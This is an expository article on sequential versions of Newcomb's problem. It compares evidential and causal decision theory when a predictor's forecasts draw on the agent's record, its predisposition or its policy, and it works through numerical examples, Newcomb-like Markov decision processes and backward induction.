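# Sequential decisions with predictors whose forecasts depend on the agent's past choices

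## What does it mean for a forecast to depend on past choices?

In decision theory, a predictor is a person, institution or machine that forecasts an agent's behaviour and sets the agent's payoffs based on that forecast. The standard problem involves a single choice. When the agent chooses several times, forecasts can depend on its past choices in more than one way. A bank that raises a customer's credit limit after two years of punctual payments is reacting to the payments. A psychologist who assessed the same customer before the first payment was due is not reacting to them, but each punctual payment is evidence that the assessment was favourable. Philosophers disagree about how much this difference should matter to a rational agent, even in the single-choice problem.

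### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000 (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and otherwise left the box empty. The agent knows all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Nozick presented the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had formulated it.

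| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But the agent has good reason to think that it will be in the left column if it one-boxes and in the right column if it two-boxes. Two theories of rational choice differ on which of these facts should determine the agent's choice.

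Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an option by the outcome the agent should expect on learning that it had chosen that option. Write S for a possible state of the world, u for the worth of an outcome, and P(S | A) for the probability of S given act A. Then

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S).

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an option by its expected effects. It divides the possibilities into states K that the act cannot influence, and leaves their probabilities as they are:

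U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K).

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state the problem with a predictor who has been right in 99% of previous cases. If the agent takes 99% as the probability of a correct forecast whichever option it picks, and values money in proportion to its amount, EDT gives

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

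V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to know p.

The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. With reliability q, one-boxing has evidential value 1,000,000q, and two-boxing has 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q. One-boxing therefore has the higher value when q exceeds 0.5005. Lewis (1979) generalized this result in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. If r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. Average reliability is the mean of the probability of a correct forecast given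 one-boxing and the probability of a correct forecast given two-boxing.

A predictor's good track record does not guarantee that EDT recommends one-boxing. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time. Yet the probability of a correct forecast is 0 given one-boxing and 1 given two-boxing, so the average of these probabilities is 0.5, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* uses a stronger requirement, on which a prediction is 90% reliable only if, given that you choose an option, there is a 90% chance that the predictor forecast that option, however your deliberation went beforehand.

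People who favour one-boxing point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a reply for two-boxers: people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket would make nobody rich. On this view, the one-boxers were given better boxes and then left $1,000 behind. In another argument from the same chapter, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and may signal which option is better for you. She would signal "take both" whether the box was empty or full, so you know her advice without receiving it. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than fifty years.

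Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that the apparent conflict arises only when the problem's Bayes net, the diagram of which variables depend on which, is specified carelessly. Whether or not this solves the single-choice puzzle, specifying the Bayes net carefully is sound advice for sequences, where "the predictor is right 99% of the time" leaves even more unspecified.

### Choosing more than once

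Suppose an agent faces a pair of boxes in each of two rounds. Each moment when it must act is a choice point. A plan names one act for each choice point, so there are four plans for two rounds and 1,024 for ten. The acts in a plan don't depend on what the agent learns along the way. A policy gives an act for every history the agent might observe. If the agent opens the first opaque box before the second round, there are four possible histories by the second choice, because it took one box or two and the million was there or not. The agent then has two possible acts in each of five situations (the first choice, and the second choice after each of the four histories), which gives 32 policies even without randomising.

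The agent's beliefs also change between rounds, partly because of its own behaviour. Suppose a psychologist tested the agent last year and filed a single verdict, "one-boxer" or "two-boxer". In both rounds, the organisers fill the opaque box only if the verdict is "one-boxer", and every opaque box stays shut until the end. The agent initially gives each verdict a probability of 50%, and it thinks that 99% of people with either verdict act accordingly in the first round. By Bayes's rule, taking one box in that round raises its probability of a "one-boxer" verdict to 99%, and taking two lowers it to 1%.

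Gallow has a notation for the standpoint an agent reaches by learning only that it has chosen Y. From there, the causal value of an option X is

U_Y(X) = Σ P(K | Y) × u(X and K).

He uses it to ask how an option would look once the agent had settled on that option or on a rival. In a sequence, the agent is actually in this position, because it has done Y by the second round. With the psychologist's verdict, an agent that took one box in round one values one-boxing in round two at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000. If it had taken both boxes, it would value them at $10,000 and $11,000. CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 either way, but the agent's expectations for the second round differ by $980,000, even though its first-round choice added no money to the second box.

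So a causal decision theorist learns from past acts just as an evidential one does. Under CDT, an agent sets aside the evidence an act provides only when evaluating that same act. After the first choice, the agent updates on it as on any other fact, then holds the updated probabilities fixed when evaluating the second.

### Three sources of a forecast

Whether a forecast depends on a past choice is determined by where the forecast gets its information, not by whether it was made before the first choice or between rounds. Lewis wrote that what matters in Newcomb's problem is that the agent's choice has no effect on the prediction. Making the prediction early is one way to ensure this, but the predictor could also make it during or after the choice without altering the problem. If the psychologist's assistant scores last year's test paper on the night between the two rounds, the agent's first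 choice has no more influence on the score than if the assistant had scored it a year ago. A causal graph shows where a forecast gets its information, using a node for each event and an arrow wherever one event directly influences another.

A record-based forecast is based on what the agent has done. In the graph, arrows run from the first act to the record, from the record to the second forecast, from that forecast to the contents of the second box, and from those contents to the second payoff. The second act also has an arrow to the second payoff, but none to the second forecast. An everyday example is a lender who sets the terms of a loan after reading the borrower's repayment history. Deciding to repay the loan already on offer cannot change its terms, but it can change the terms of the next one.

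A causal agent can therefore gain by acting well now. The philosopher Schwarz illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose they play repeatedly for money, and one player is sure that the other plays tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move. That player earns $1,005 by cooperating in every round but the last, and $510 by always defecting. Schwarz concludes that a player who cares about the total is not playing a repeated series of true prisoner's dilemmas, because cooperation is never the best choice in a true one. Likewise, an agent who cares about the total is not facing a series of true Newcomb's problems if the predictor reads the record of the agent's past choices.

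Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, argues that the whole dispute arises because Nozick's set-up is ambiguous between a single game and a repeated one. He says the agent should take both boxes in the single game and one box if the game repeats indefinitely. But the game theory behind this advice relies on players who respond to earlier moves, so repetition alone is not enough to justify taking one box. If the predictor had fixed a thousand forecasts before the first round, a causal agent would have no more reason to leave the $1,000 in round 500 than in a game played once.

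Those thousand sealed forecasts and the verdict of the psychologist who tested you last year are all advance forecasts. In the graph for this kind of forecast, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to the forecast and to each act, but no arrow joins an act to the forecast. The acts and the forecast are correlated because the predisposition causes them all, just as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are correlated because they share that bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads, though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

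An agent that knew its predisposition exactly would get no such evidence from its acts. The predisposition would screen off act from forecast, so an agent that knew it could learn nothing more about either one from the other. Ellery Eells used this to defend EDT. He held that the common cause is a rational agent's beliefs and desires, and that if the agent knows these by introspection, EDT, like CDT, recommends two-boxing. His critics answer that many agents lack this self-knowledge, and that the two theories can still give different recommendations when the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. The agent in the two-round example was in that position, since otherwise it could not have learned so much from its first choice.

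"Depends on" thus has a causal sense for record-based forecasts and only a probabilistic one for advance forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues describe the kind of experiment that would distinguish the two by measuring an act's causal effect. The experimenter assigns acts at random to similar agents in the same situation, from outside, so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. If randomly chosen borrowers were made to pay on time, lenders would offer them better terms the next year. By contrast, making randomly chosen subjects take one box would not change their test results from the year before, even though one-boxers have better results among people who choose for themselves.

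CDT's formula registers the difference if one writes it out in the fuller version due to Brian Skyrms, which separates factors K that the act cannot influence from factors C that it may:

U(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K and A) × u(A and K and C).

When the agent evaluates its first act, the next record-based forecast belongs among the Cs, the factors the act can influence, so its probability varies with the act. A forecast made in advance belongs among the Ks, the factors outside the agent's influence. EDT doesn't require this distinction, because conditional probability reflects both causal and non-causal connections between act and forecast. This leaves open which assumptions about independent trials still hold in each case.

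A policy-based forecast draws on the agent's decision rule itself. For example, if you were a bidding program, a programmer who had read your code would know what you would bid at every price, including prices that no auction will ever reach. Similarly, Lewis's favourite method of prediction is to build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does. MacDermott and colleagues remark that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracular predictors, whereas an AI system's source code can be duplicated or inspected by others.

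Their graph for a single choice adds a node for the agent's decision rule and one for the predictor's method. Arrows run from the decision rule to the act and to the predictor's method, and from that method to the forecast. Over several rounds, arrows would run from the same rule to every act. This resembles the graph with a predisposition, but the forecast can now depend on behaviour that never occurs. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one of them only if it forecasts that the agent would take just that box upon seeing the money there. An agent that finds the box empty never reaches the situation that the forecast was about, so even a complete record of its acts may not show whether the predictor was right.

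In this graph, the agent's decision rule causally influences the forecast, but the act does not. An agent that could choose its rule before the predictor read it would therefore have a causal reason to choose a good one. CDT instead evaluates an act as if something outside the agent had set it, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act and removes any evidence the act might give about the predictor. Some other theories still evaluate whole policies even after the predictor has read the rule.

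### What the agent assumes about its later choices

Every choice but the last raises the question of what the agent will do next. EDT and CDT alone do not determine the answer, and much of the disagreement about sequences comes from different answers to this question.

The agent might treat each round as if it were the only one. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box in round two only if the agent took one box in round one. A causal agent that ignores round two will take both boxes in round one, for an extra $1,000, and will then find the opaque box in round two empty. If it instead predicts its later choice, it sees that it will take both boxes in round two whatever happens. Taking one box in round one then costs it $1,000 but raises its round-two payoff from $1,000 to $1,001,000, a net gain of $999,000.

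The literature usually assumes that agents can predict their own choices. Gallow applies this assumption to problems in which the agent may take a box now or pass it up and pick from the others later. If you know that you would later pick box C, then declining box A amounts to choosing C over A. He assumes the agent is certain to stay rational, keep its desires and learn nothing unexpected. Isaac Levi objected to a related assumption. He held that an agent cannot, while deliberating, have degrees of belief about what it will do, and that without a probability for the act, EDT's conditional probabilities are undefined. James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including its own acts. Levi's objection seems weaker for later choices, since the agent is not yet deliberating about them.

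Finally, the agent might bind itself to a plan. Suppose that before the psychologist's test it can sign a contract that forces it to take one box, and that the test is 99% reliable for people with and without contracts. Signing before the test influences the verdict, so a causal agent that expects to two-box otherwise would pay up to $979,000 to sign, the difference between the $990,000 and the $11,000 computed earlier. A day after the test, signing the same contract would bring it no benefit and cost it $1,000. Causal decision theorists can accept both results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

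An agent without a contract or another way to bind itself controls only its current choice, not the whole sequence. On a common view, a sequence is therefore rational if each choice in it is. Separability means judging each choice by what lies ahead, given the agent's current beliefs. An agent that cannot bind itself may then reach predictable ruin through a series of rational choices, much as sensible herders can ruin their common pasture. Gallow accepts this consequence of separability.

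## Which independence assumptions fail?

A person who bets on a fair roulette wheel all evening can treat each spin as a fresh problem. The bet has no effect on the ball and carries no information about where it will land, and earlier spins make no difference to later ones. Someone who reasons the same way about a series of predictions makes five assumptions:

1. The present act does not cause the present forecast.
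2. The present act is no evidence about the present forecast, given what the agent already knows.
3. The present act does not cause later forecasts.
4. Rounds are independent trials, so the acts and forecasts of one round are no evidence about those of another.
5. Separability holds, so each choice should depend only on what lies ahead and on current beliefs.

Which of these assumptions fail depends on where the predictor gets its information. On the ordinary view of causation, an act does not cause the forecast made about it.

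Some philosophers dispute even this. Gallow's review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* describes an argument by Huw Price and Yang Liu, who hold that facts about causation rest on facts about rational choice. On their view, if one-boxing is an effective way to get the million, it causes the million to be there, so EDT and CDT agree. Most of the literature keeps the ordinary view that causes do not work backwards in time.

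### An agent with one of two dispositions

Rounds can fail to be independent simply because the agent doesn't fully know itself. Suppose it has one of two dispositions and gives each a probability of 50%. With the one-boxing disposition it takes one box 90% of the time, and with the two-boxing disposition 10% of the time. Given the disposition, rounds are independent. Before the first round, the chance of one-boxing is

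0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Now the agent takes one box. By Bayes's rule, its probability of having the one-boxing disposition rises from 50% to 90%:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The chance that it will take one box in the next round rises from 50% to 82%:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If it takes one box again, the probability that it has the one-boxing disposition rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%. The chance that it one-boxes a third time is then about 89%. A longer run of one-boxing would bring that chance closer to 90%, but never above it.

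The chance of one-boxing twice is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%, whereas it would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, if these rounds were independent. The rounds are still exchangeable, which means that reordering a list of acts doesn't change its probability. For example, one-boxing twice and then two-boxing has a probability of 4.5%, and so does each of the other two orders. The agent's beliefs about its disposition don't depend on the order either, because each one-boxing multiplies the odds of the one-boxing disposition by nine and each two-boxing divides them by nine.

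A theorem of Bruno de Finetti's shows that this example is fairly general. Anyone who regards an infinite sequence of two-way outcomes as exchangeable assigns the same probabilities as someone who believes in independent trials with an unknown bias. So an agent that sees no information in the order of its choices has beliefs of this form, whether or not it thinks about dispositions.

If a predictor bases its forecasts on the agent's record, the order of the agent's past acts can matter. Suppose the forecast for round three copies the act of round two. An agent that one-boxed and then two-boxed will find the third opaque box empty, and an agent that two-boxed and then one-boxed will find it full. The rounds would be dependent even if the agent chose every act by tossing a fair coin, because the toss in round two would determine the contents of the opaque box in round three.

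With a policy-based predictor, the result depends on what the agent knows about its policy. An agent that knows it will take one box with 70% probability in every round, whatever has happened so far, learns nothing about later rounds from earlier ones. If it doesn't know the probability, it is in the same position as the agent with two dispositions. A policy may also respond to the agent's history, for instance by alternating between one box and two, in which case the acts are neither independent nor exchangeable.

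### What the present act reveals

Suppose a psychologist learns the agent's disposition before the first round and forecasts the likelier act for every round. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* describes a predictor of this kind, who relies on a psychological state that later causes the choice. The agent's acts don't cause any of the forecasts, including those for later rounds. But in the first round, the probability that the opaque box is full is 90% if the agent takes one box and 10% if it takes two. If the agent takes one box in the first round, these probabilities are 98.8% and 50% in the second.

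EDT uses those two conditional figures. CDT uses the 90% that the agent had reached before its second choice, whichever option it evaluates. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) generalize this difference in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They model an agent in an environment whose hidden state s can influence both the agent's acts and its observations. If h is the history so far and a is the act under evaluation, the causal agent uses P(s | h) and the evidential agent uses P(s | h and a). Both condition on past acts, which are part of h. If only one hidden state is possible, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree.

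If an agent knew its disposition, that knowledge would screen off its act from the forecast, so the act would give it no further evidence about the opaque box. A long record can have nearly the same effect. After four one-boxings in a row, a fifth would still be worth about $1,350 as evidence about the current opaque box, more than the $1,000 in the transparent one. After five, a sixth would be worth only about $150. An evidential agent that counts only the current round's money would therefore take both boxes in round six.

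A difficulty with this calculation is that an agent that foresees switching in round six can't also believe that it will probably take one box then, as the one-boxing disposition implies. Everitt and colleagues face a similar mismatch. Their agent follows a deterministic policy, but its model of the world must give every act a nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't consider what each act would indicate.

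When forecasts are based on the agent's record, its memory of that record screens off its current act from the forecast. Suppose round two is the last, and its forecast copies the agent's act in round one. An agent that remembers that act knows what is in the box, and its second act gives it no further evidence, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing. Now suppose an agent with two possible dispositions has forgotten round one. Because its acts are exchangeable, its current act is evidence about its earlier one, and taking one box now makes it 82% likely that it took one box then. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. The predictor uses the same method in both cases, so the agent's forgetting alone reverses EDT's recommendation.

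Seeing the forecast has the same effect as remembering the record. MacDermott and colleagues show this for Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's decision rule. The act is still evidence about the rule, but the agent can already see whether the money is there, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

According to Gallow, José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that in realistic cases an agent can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before it decides, so its act adds no information about the prediction and EDT agrees with CDT. This is more plausible for record-based forecasts than for advance ones. A borrower can usually look up her own credit history, but the subject of a psychological test may be unable to see the verdict in the psychologist's files.

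### Why a hit rate is not enough

The two-disposition example also shows how little a predictor's hit rate reveals about the choice at hand. The psychologist is right 90% of the time in every round. But in round two, after one one-boxing, the forecast is 98.8% likely to be right if the agent takes one box and only 50% likely if it takes two. The 90% is the average of these figures, weighted by how likely each act is:

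0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.90.

EDT needs the two separate figures because a single hit rate isn't enough to determine the probability of each state given each act. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) explains that Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory adds a table of these probabilities to the table of outcomes.

Base rates matter even in a single round, as with the predictor who forecast two-boxing for everybody. In the formal version of Newcomb's problem that Everitt and colleagues use, the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the agent's act matches the contents with the same high probability in either case. By Bayes's rule, the forecast is then equally reliable for both options. If the match probability is 99% but only one box in ten is full, the forecast is right about 91.7% of the time when the agent one-boxes and 99.9% of the time when it two-boxes.

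For a record-based predictor, let f be the agent's probability, given its record, that the forecast is "one-boxing". If the present act gives no further evidence about the forecast, the forecast is correct with probability f given one-boxing and 1 − f given two-boxing. These add up to 1, so the average reliability in Lewis's formula is 0.5 however often the predictor has been right, which is below the 0.5005 needed for EDT to recommend one-boxing for the sake of the current round.

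*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an existing predictor of this sort, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by forecasting its human opponents' moves from past moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A player who could run the same program on her own record would already know its next move, so choosing rock over paper would give her no new information about it.

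The agent needs to know what information the predictor has. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) makes the verdict in Newcomb's problem depend on this, and favours one-boxing if the agent believes the predictor's data make it nearly omniscient.

Even complete statistics on acts and box contents may not determine how a causal agent behaves. For any model with several hidden states, Everitt and colleagues construct another with a single hidden state and the same probabilities for everything the agent does and observes. Evidential agents behave identically in both models, but causal agents may not. Someone therefore has to decide which correlations come from a hidden common cause, and Everitt and colleagues say there is still no general principle for doing so.

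### Separability and the record

Economists define separability with decision trees, diagrams in which each choice or chance event branches into its possible outcomes. Separability requires the agent to choose the same option at each choice point as it would if the part of the tree from that point onward were a separate problem.

*Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) tested whether risks people have already survived affect their later choices. One group chose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. Participants in two other groups reached the same choice only if they survived a lottery with a 75% overall chance of eliminating them. The lottery was a single draw for one group and six draws for the other. The experimenters found no evidence that this history affected people's choices.

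Mark Machina argued that history could affect the choices of agents who depart from expected utility theory. Such an agent may prefer a certain £8 to an 80% chance of £14, yet prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. Suppose the agent must first win a lottery, with a 25% chance of success, to reach the choice between the certain £8 and the gamble. The gamble is then a 20% chance of £14 when judged from the start of the tree, so Machina's agent would take it. His dispute with defenders of separability concerns the agent's attitude to risk. Predictors raise another difficulty, because removing a choice from its tree may change what its options pay.

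At first sight this happens with record-based forecasts. Suppose the opaque box in each round is full only if the agent took one box in the round before. Two agents now face what looks like the same pair of boxes, but taking both pays $1,001,000 to one of them and $1,000 to the other. The description of the situation has left out the record. Write r for the record, u(r, a) for the expected payoff of act a in the current round given r, and ra for the record with a added. The most that the agent can expect from round t onwards is then

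W(t, r) = the highest value, over acts a, of u(r, a) + W(t + 1, ra),

with W equal to zero after the last round. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to a choice point that the agent has passed or can no longer reach. Agents with the same record who act alike from now on have the same expected payoffs, so separability holds again. Often a summary of the record is enough. For a predictor that uses the frequency of one-boxing, the agent needs only the number of rounds so far and the number in which it took one box.

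Advance forecasts need a different addition, the agent's current probabilities for its dispositions. In the two-disposition example, these probabilities depend only on how many more times the agent has one-boxed than two-boxed. The remaining problem must also include any earlier boxes that are still shut, because the economists' trees put outcomes at the ends of the branches. For an evidential agent that has one-boxed once, the expected contents of the *first* opaque box depend on its second choice. They are $988,000 if it one-boxes again and $500,000 if it two-boxes. A causal agent with the same history values the first box at $900,000 either way.

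Policy-based forecasts are harder to accommodate. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's policy before round one, and fills the opaque box in round two if and only if the policy would take one box in that round whatever the agent did in round one. Ann's policy is to always take one box. Ben's is to take one box in round one and repeat his round-one choice in round two. Both take one box twice. Ann finds $1,000,000 in the second opaque box, but Ben finds nothing, because he would have taken two boxes in round two if he had taken two in round one. Their records and acts are the same, so no function u(r, a) of record and act can give both of them the right payoff.

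A causal decision theorist can reply that the predictor has finished reading by the time Ben reaches round two, so Ben should treat the contents of the box as settled. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends the general idea behind this reply, comparing an agent's later acts, which the agent can't yet control, to another person's. This gives Ben a reason to follow separability as a rule of choice, but it doesn't make his payoffs independent of what he would do elsewhere.

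### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A predictor that relies on a record of the agent's past choices fits this model if the state includes that record. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues define a broader class of problems in which rewards and next states may also depend directly on the agent's policy, including the probabilities with which it randomises.

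In their version of Newcomb's problem, the policy takes one box with probability p, and the opaque box is full with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. For any fixed policy, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5. But the policy as a whole is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p is 1. The best policy always takes the act that is worth 5 less.

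The Bellman equation holds in ordinary Markov decision processes but fails here. It equates the value of a state under the best policy with the value of the best single act there, given the best choices afterwards. The best policy is worth 10, but two-boxing under that policy is worth 15. An agent can't regularly earn 15, because regularly two-boxing would be a different policy, under which the opaque box would be full less often. Adding the policy to the state doesn't restore the equation, because the agent would change that part of the state by changing how it chooses.

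Bell and colleagues point out that the more common version of Newcomb's problem does fit the ordinary model. If the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed 99% accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, one-boxing can be modelled as yielding the million with probability 99% and two-boxing with probability 1%. A causal decision theorist would object that this treats a correlation as an effect of the act.

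Sorted by the source of the forecast, the five assumptions fare as follows:

| Assumption | Record-based forecast | Advance forecast | Policy-based forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present act does not cause the present forecast | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The present act is no evidence about the present forecast | Holds if the agent knows its record | Fails, unless the agent knows its predisposition or the forecast | Fails, unless the agent knows its policy or the forecast |
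| The present act does not cause later forecasts | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Rounds are independent trials | Fails | Fails while the predisposition is unknown, though rounds may be exchangeable | Fails if the policy is unknown or responds to history |
| Separability | Holds once the state includes the record | Holds once beliefs reflect past acts | Fails, because payoffs depend on what the agent would do elsewhere |

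## What should an agent do when the predictor learns from its record?

When forecasts are based on the agent's record, even a causal agent can have a reason to one-box. The strength of that reason depends on how far a single choice moves the forecasts still to come. Take an agent that remembers its whole record, knows how the predictor turns that record into forecasts, and wants as much money as possible in total. (An agent that doesn't know the rule also has to learn it, which brings problems of its own.)

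### A predictor that copies the last choice

Suppose the agent plays ten rounds of Newcomb's problem with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. In the first round, a coin toss determines whether the opaque box is full. In each later round, the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent one-boxed in the previous round.

The agent takes the opaque box whether it one-boxes or two-boxes, so it always collects what the predictor put there. As in the two-round version, one-boxing before the last round gives up $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round. One-boxing in round ten gives up $1,000 without adding anything later, because there is no round eleven. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing in the first nine rounds and two-boxing in the tenth. Not counting the first opaque box, this plan earns $9,001,000, compared with $9,000,000 for one-boxing every time and $10,000 for two-boxing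 every time.

EDT recommends the same choices, because once the agent takes its remembered record into account, its act gives no further evidence about the forecast for that round. The act is still evidence about the next box, but only because it determines what the predictor will put there.

An evidential agent might be unsure of its later choices and take one-boxing now as a sign that it will one-box again. Through round eight, this would only strengthen the case for one-boxing. In round nine, it would slightly weaken the case, since one-boxing in round ten wastes $1,000, but that is far less than the million at stake. In round ten, there are no later choices to learn about.

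If the agent follows this advice, the predictor is right in eight of the nine rounds it forecasts from the record. It is wrong only in round ten, when the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. That outcome should almost never occur in Newcomb's problem, but here the agent can plan it from the start.

One-boxing can still be the better choice when the predictor is less reliable than this. Suppose it misreads the previous choice with probability e. One-boxing then raises the chance of a full box in the next round from e to 1 − e, which is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − 2e). This exceeds the $1,000 gained by two-boxing as long as e is below 49.95%. If the predictor misreads four choices in ten, for example, one-boxing adds $200,000 to the expected value of the next round.

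### A predictor that uses the whole record

Suppose the chance that the opaque box is full equals the agent's share of one-boxing so far, with a fresh random draw in each round. If a full opaque box holds $1,000,000, the agent would one-box in the first nine of ten rounds, because even in round nine one-boxing raises the chance of a full tenth box by 1/9. The problem is more interesting if a full opaque box holds only $3,000 and the transparent box still holds $1,000.

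Before round s + 1, the predictor divides the number of one-boxings by s. One-boxing in round t adds one to that number in every later round, so it raises the chance of a full box in round s + 1 by 1/s, for each s from t to 9. The expected gain is

3,000 × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/9).

One-boxing costs $1,000, so the agent should one-box in round t if the sum of 1/s from s = t to 9 exceeds 1/3.

| Round t | Sum of 1/s from t to 9 | Expected later gain from one-boxing |
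|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.546 | $1,637 |
| 7 | 0.379 | $1,137 |
| 8 | 0.236 | $708 |
| 9 | 0.111 | $333 |

The agent one-boxes through round seven and two-boxes in the last three rounds. Its expected earnings are $28,958, again excluding the first opaque box. One-boxing through round nine would earn $28,000, and one-boxing in every round would earn $27,000. EDT again recommends the same choices, because the agent knows how often it has one-boxed and the random draw is independent of what it does next.

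Even in a long game, the agent two-boxes for much more than the last few rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, it one-boxes through round 716 and two-boxes in the remaining 284. A late choice counts toward few later averages, and the long record dilutes its effect on each. Against the predictor that copies the last choice, the agent would two-box only once in 1,000 rounds.

Game theorists have studied a similar use of frequencies since 1951, when George Brown introduced a learning rule called fictitious play. A player who follows it assumes that the opponent chooses each move with a fixed probability, estimates those probabilities from the opponent's past moves, and plays the best response to that estimate. A predictor that followed this rule and aimed at accuracy would forecast whichever act the agent had taken more often.

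An agent that knows this can exploit it. With the prize again at $1,000,000, it can one-box for five rounds and two-box for the next five. One-boxing still leads five to four before round ten, so the predictor fills the box in every round from the second on. The agent earns $9,005,000. The predictor is right in only four of those nine rounds because it treats the agent's probabilities as fixed.

### When nobody knows which round is the last

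All these plans end with two-boxing because the agent knows when the game will stop. Suppose instead that after every round there is another with probability d, and that the predictor copies the last choice. One-boxing costs $1,000 for certain and brings $1,000,000 with probability d. It pays when

1,000,000 × d > 1,000,

which means when d exceeds 0.001. The agent faces the same calculation in every round, so if one-boxing pays once it always pays. The game needn't be long, either. With d just above 0.001, it lasts little more than one round on average.

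Against the predictor that uses the whole record, with the $3,000 prize, the agent doesn't one-box for ever. The game reaches round t + k with probability dᵏ, so one-boxing in round t has an expected gain of

3,000 × (d/t + d²/(t + 1) + d³/(t + 2) + …).

In round one the gain exceeds $1,000 only if d is above about 28%. If d is 90%, the gain exceeds $1,000 through round 20. From round 21 it falls short, and the agent two-boxes for the rest of the game. The agent still expects as many further rounds as it did in round one, but its record is now too long for another choice to change it much.

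### A forecaster who thinks ahead

These predictors apply fixed rules that don't take the agent's incentives into account. The one that copies the last choice fills the box in round ten, though anyone who had considered those incentives would leave it empty. Suppose the organisers instead hire a forecaster and pay her for each correct forecast. She knows that the game has ten rounds and that the agent is a causal decision theorist who cares only about money, and the agent knows that she knows this.

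In round ten, the agent will two-box because it has no further forecast to influence. The forecaster can work this out, so she will leave the tenth box empty whatever the agent's record. The agent's choice in round nine therefore can't affect the tenth box, so the agent will two-box in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to round one. The agent two-boxes ten times and earns $10,000, and all ten forecasts are correct. Against the cruder predictor, it would have earned about $9 million more.

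The argument assumes that the agent two-boxes in round ten. An evidential agent might not, because this forecaster no longer relies on a record the agent can look up. If she forecasts the agent's choice by following its reasoning, its choice in this last round may be evidence about her forecast, as in Newcomb's problem.

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) contains the best-known example of backward induction contradicting common sense. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Starting a price war resembles one-boxing because the chain gives up 2 now and can gain only by changing what later competitors expect.

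If the chain follows backward induction, it shares the market in all 20 towns and earns 40. But if its reputation for fighting kept the first 17 competitors out and it shared the last three markets, it would earn 91. Even if it had to fight ten of those 17 competitors, it would earn 41. Selten was disturbed that game theory and plausible behaviour disagreed. It seemed to him that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people act here and in prisoner's dilemmas repeated a fixed number of times.

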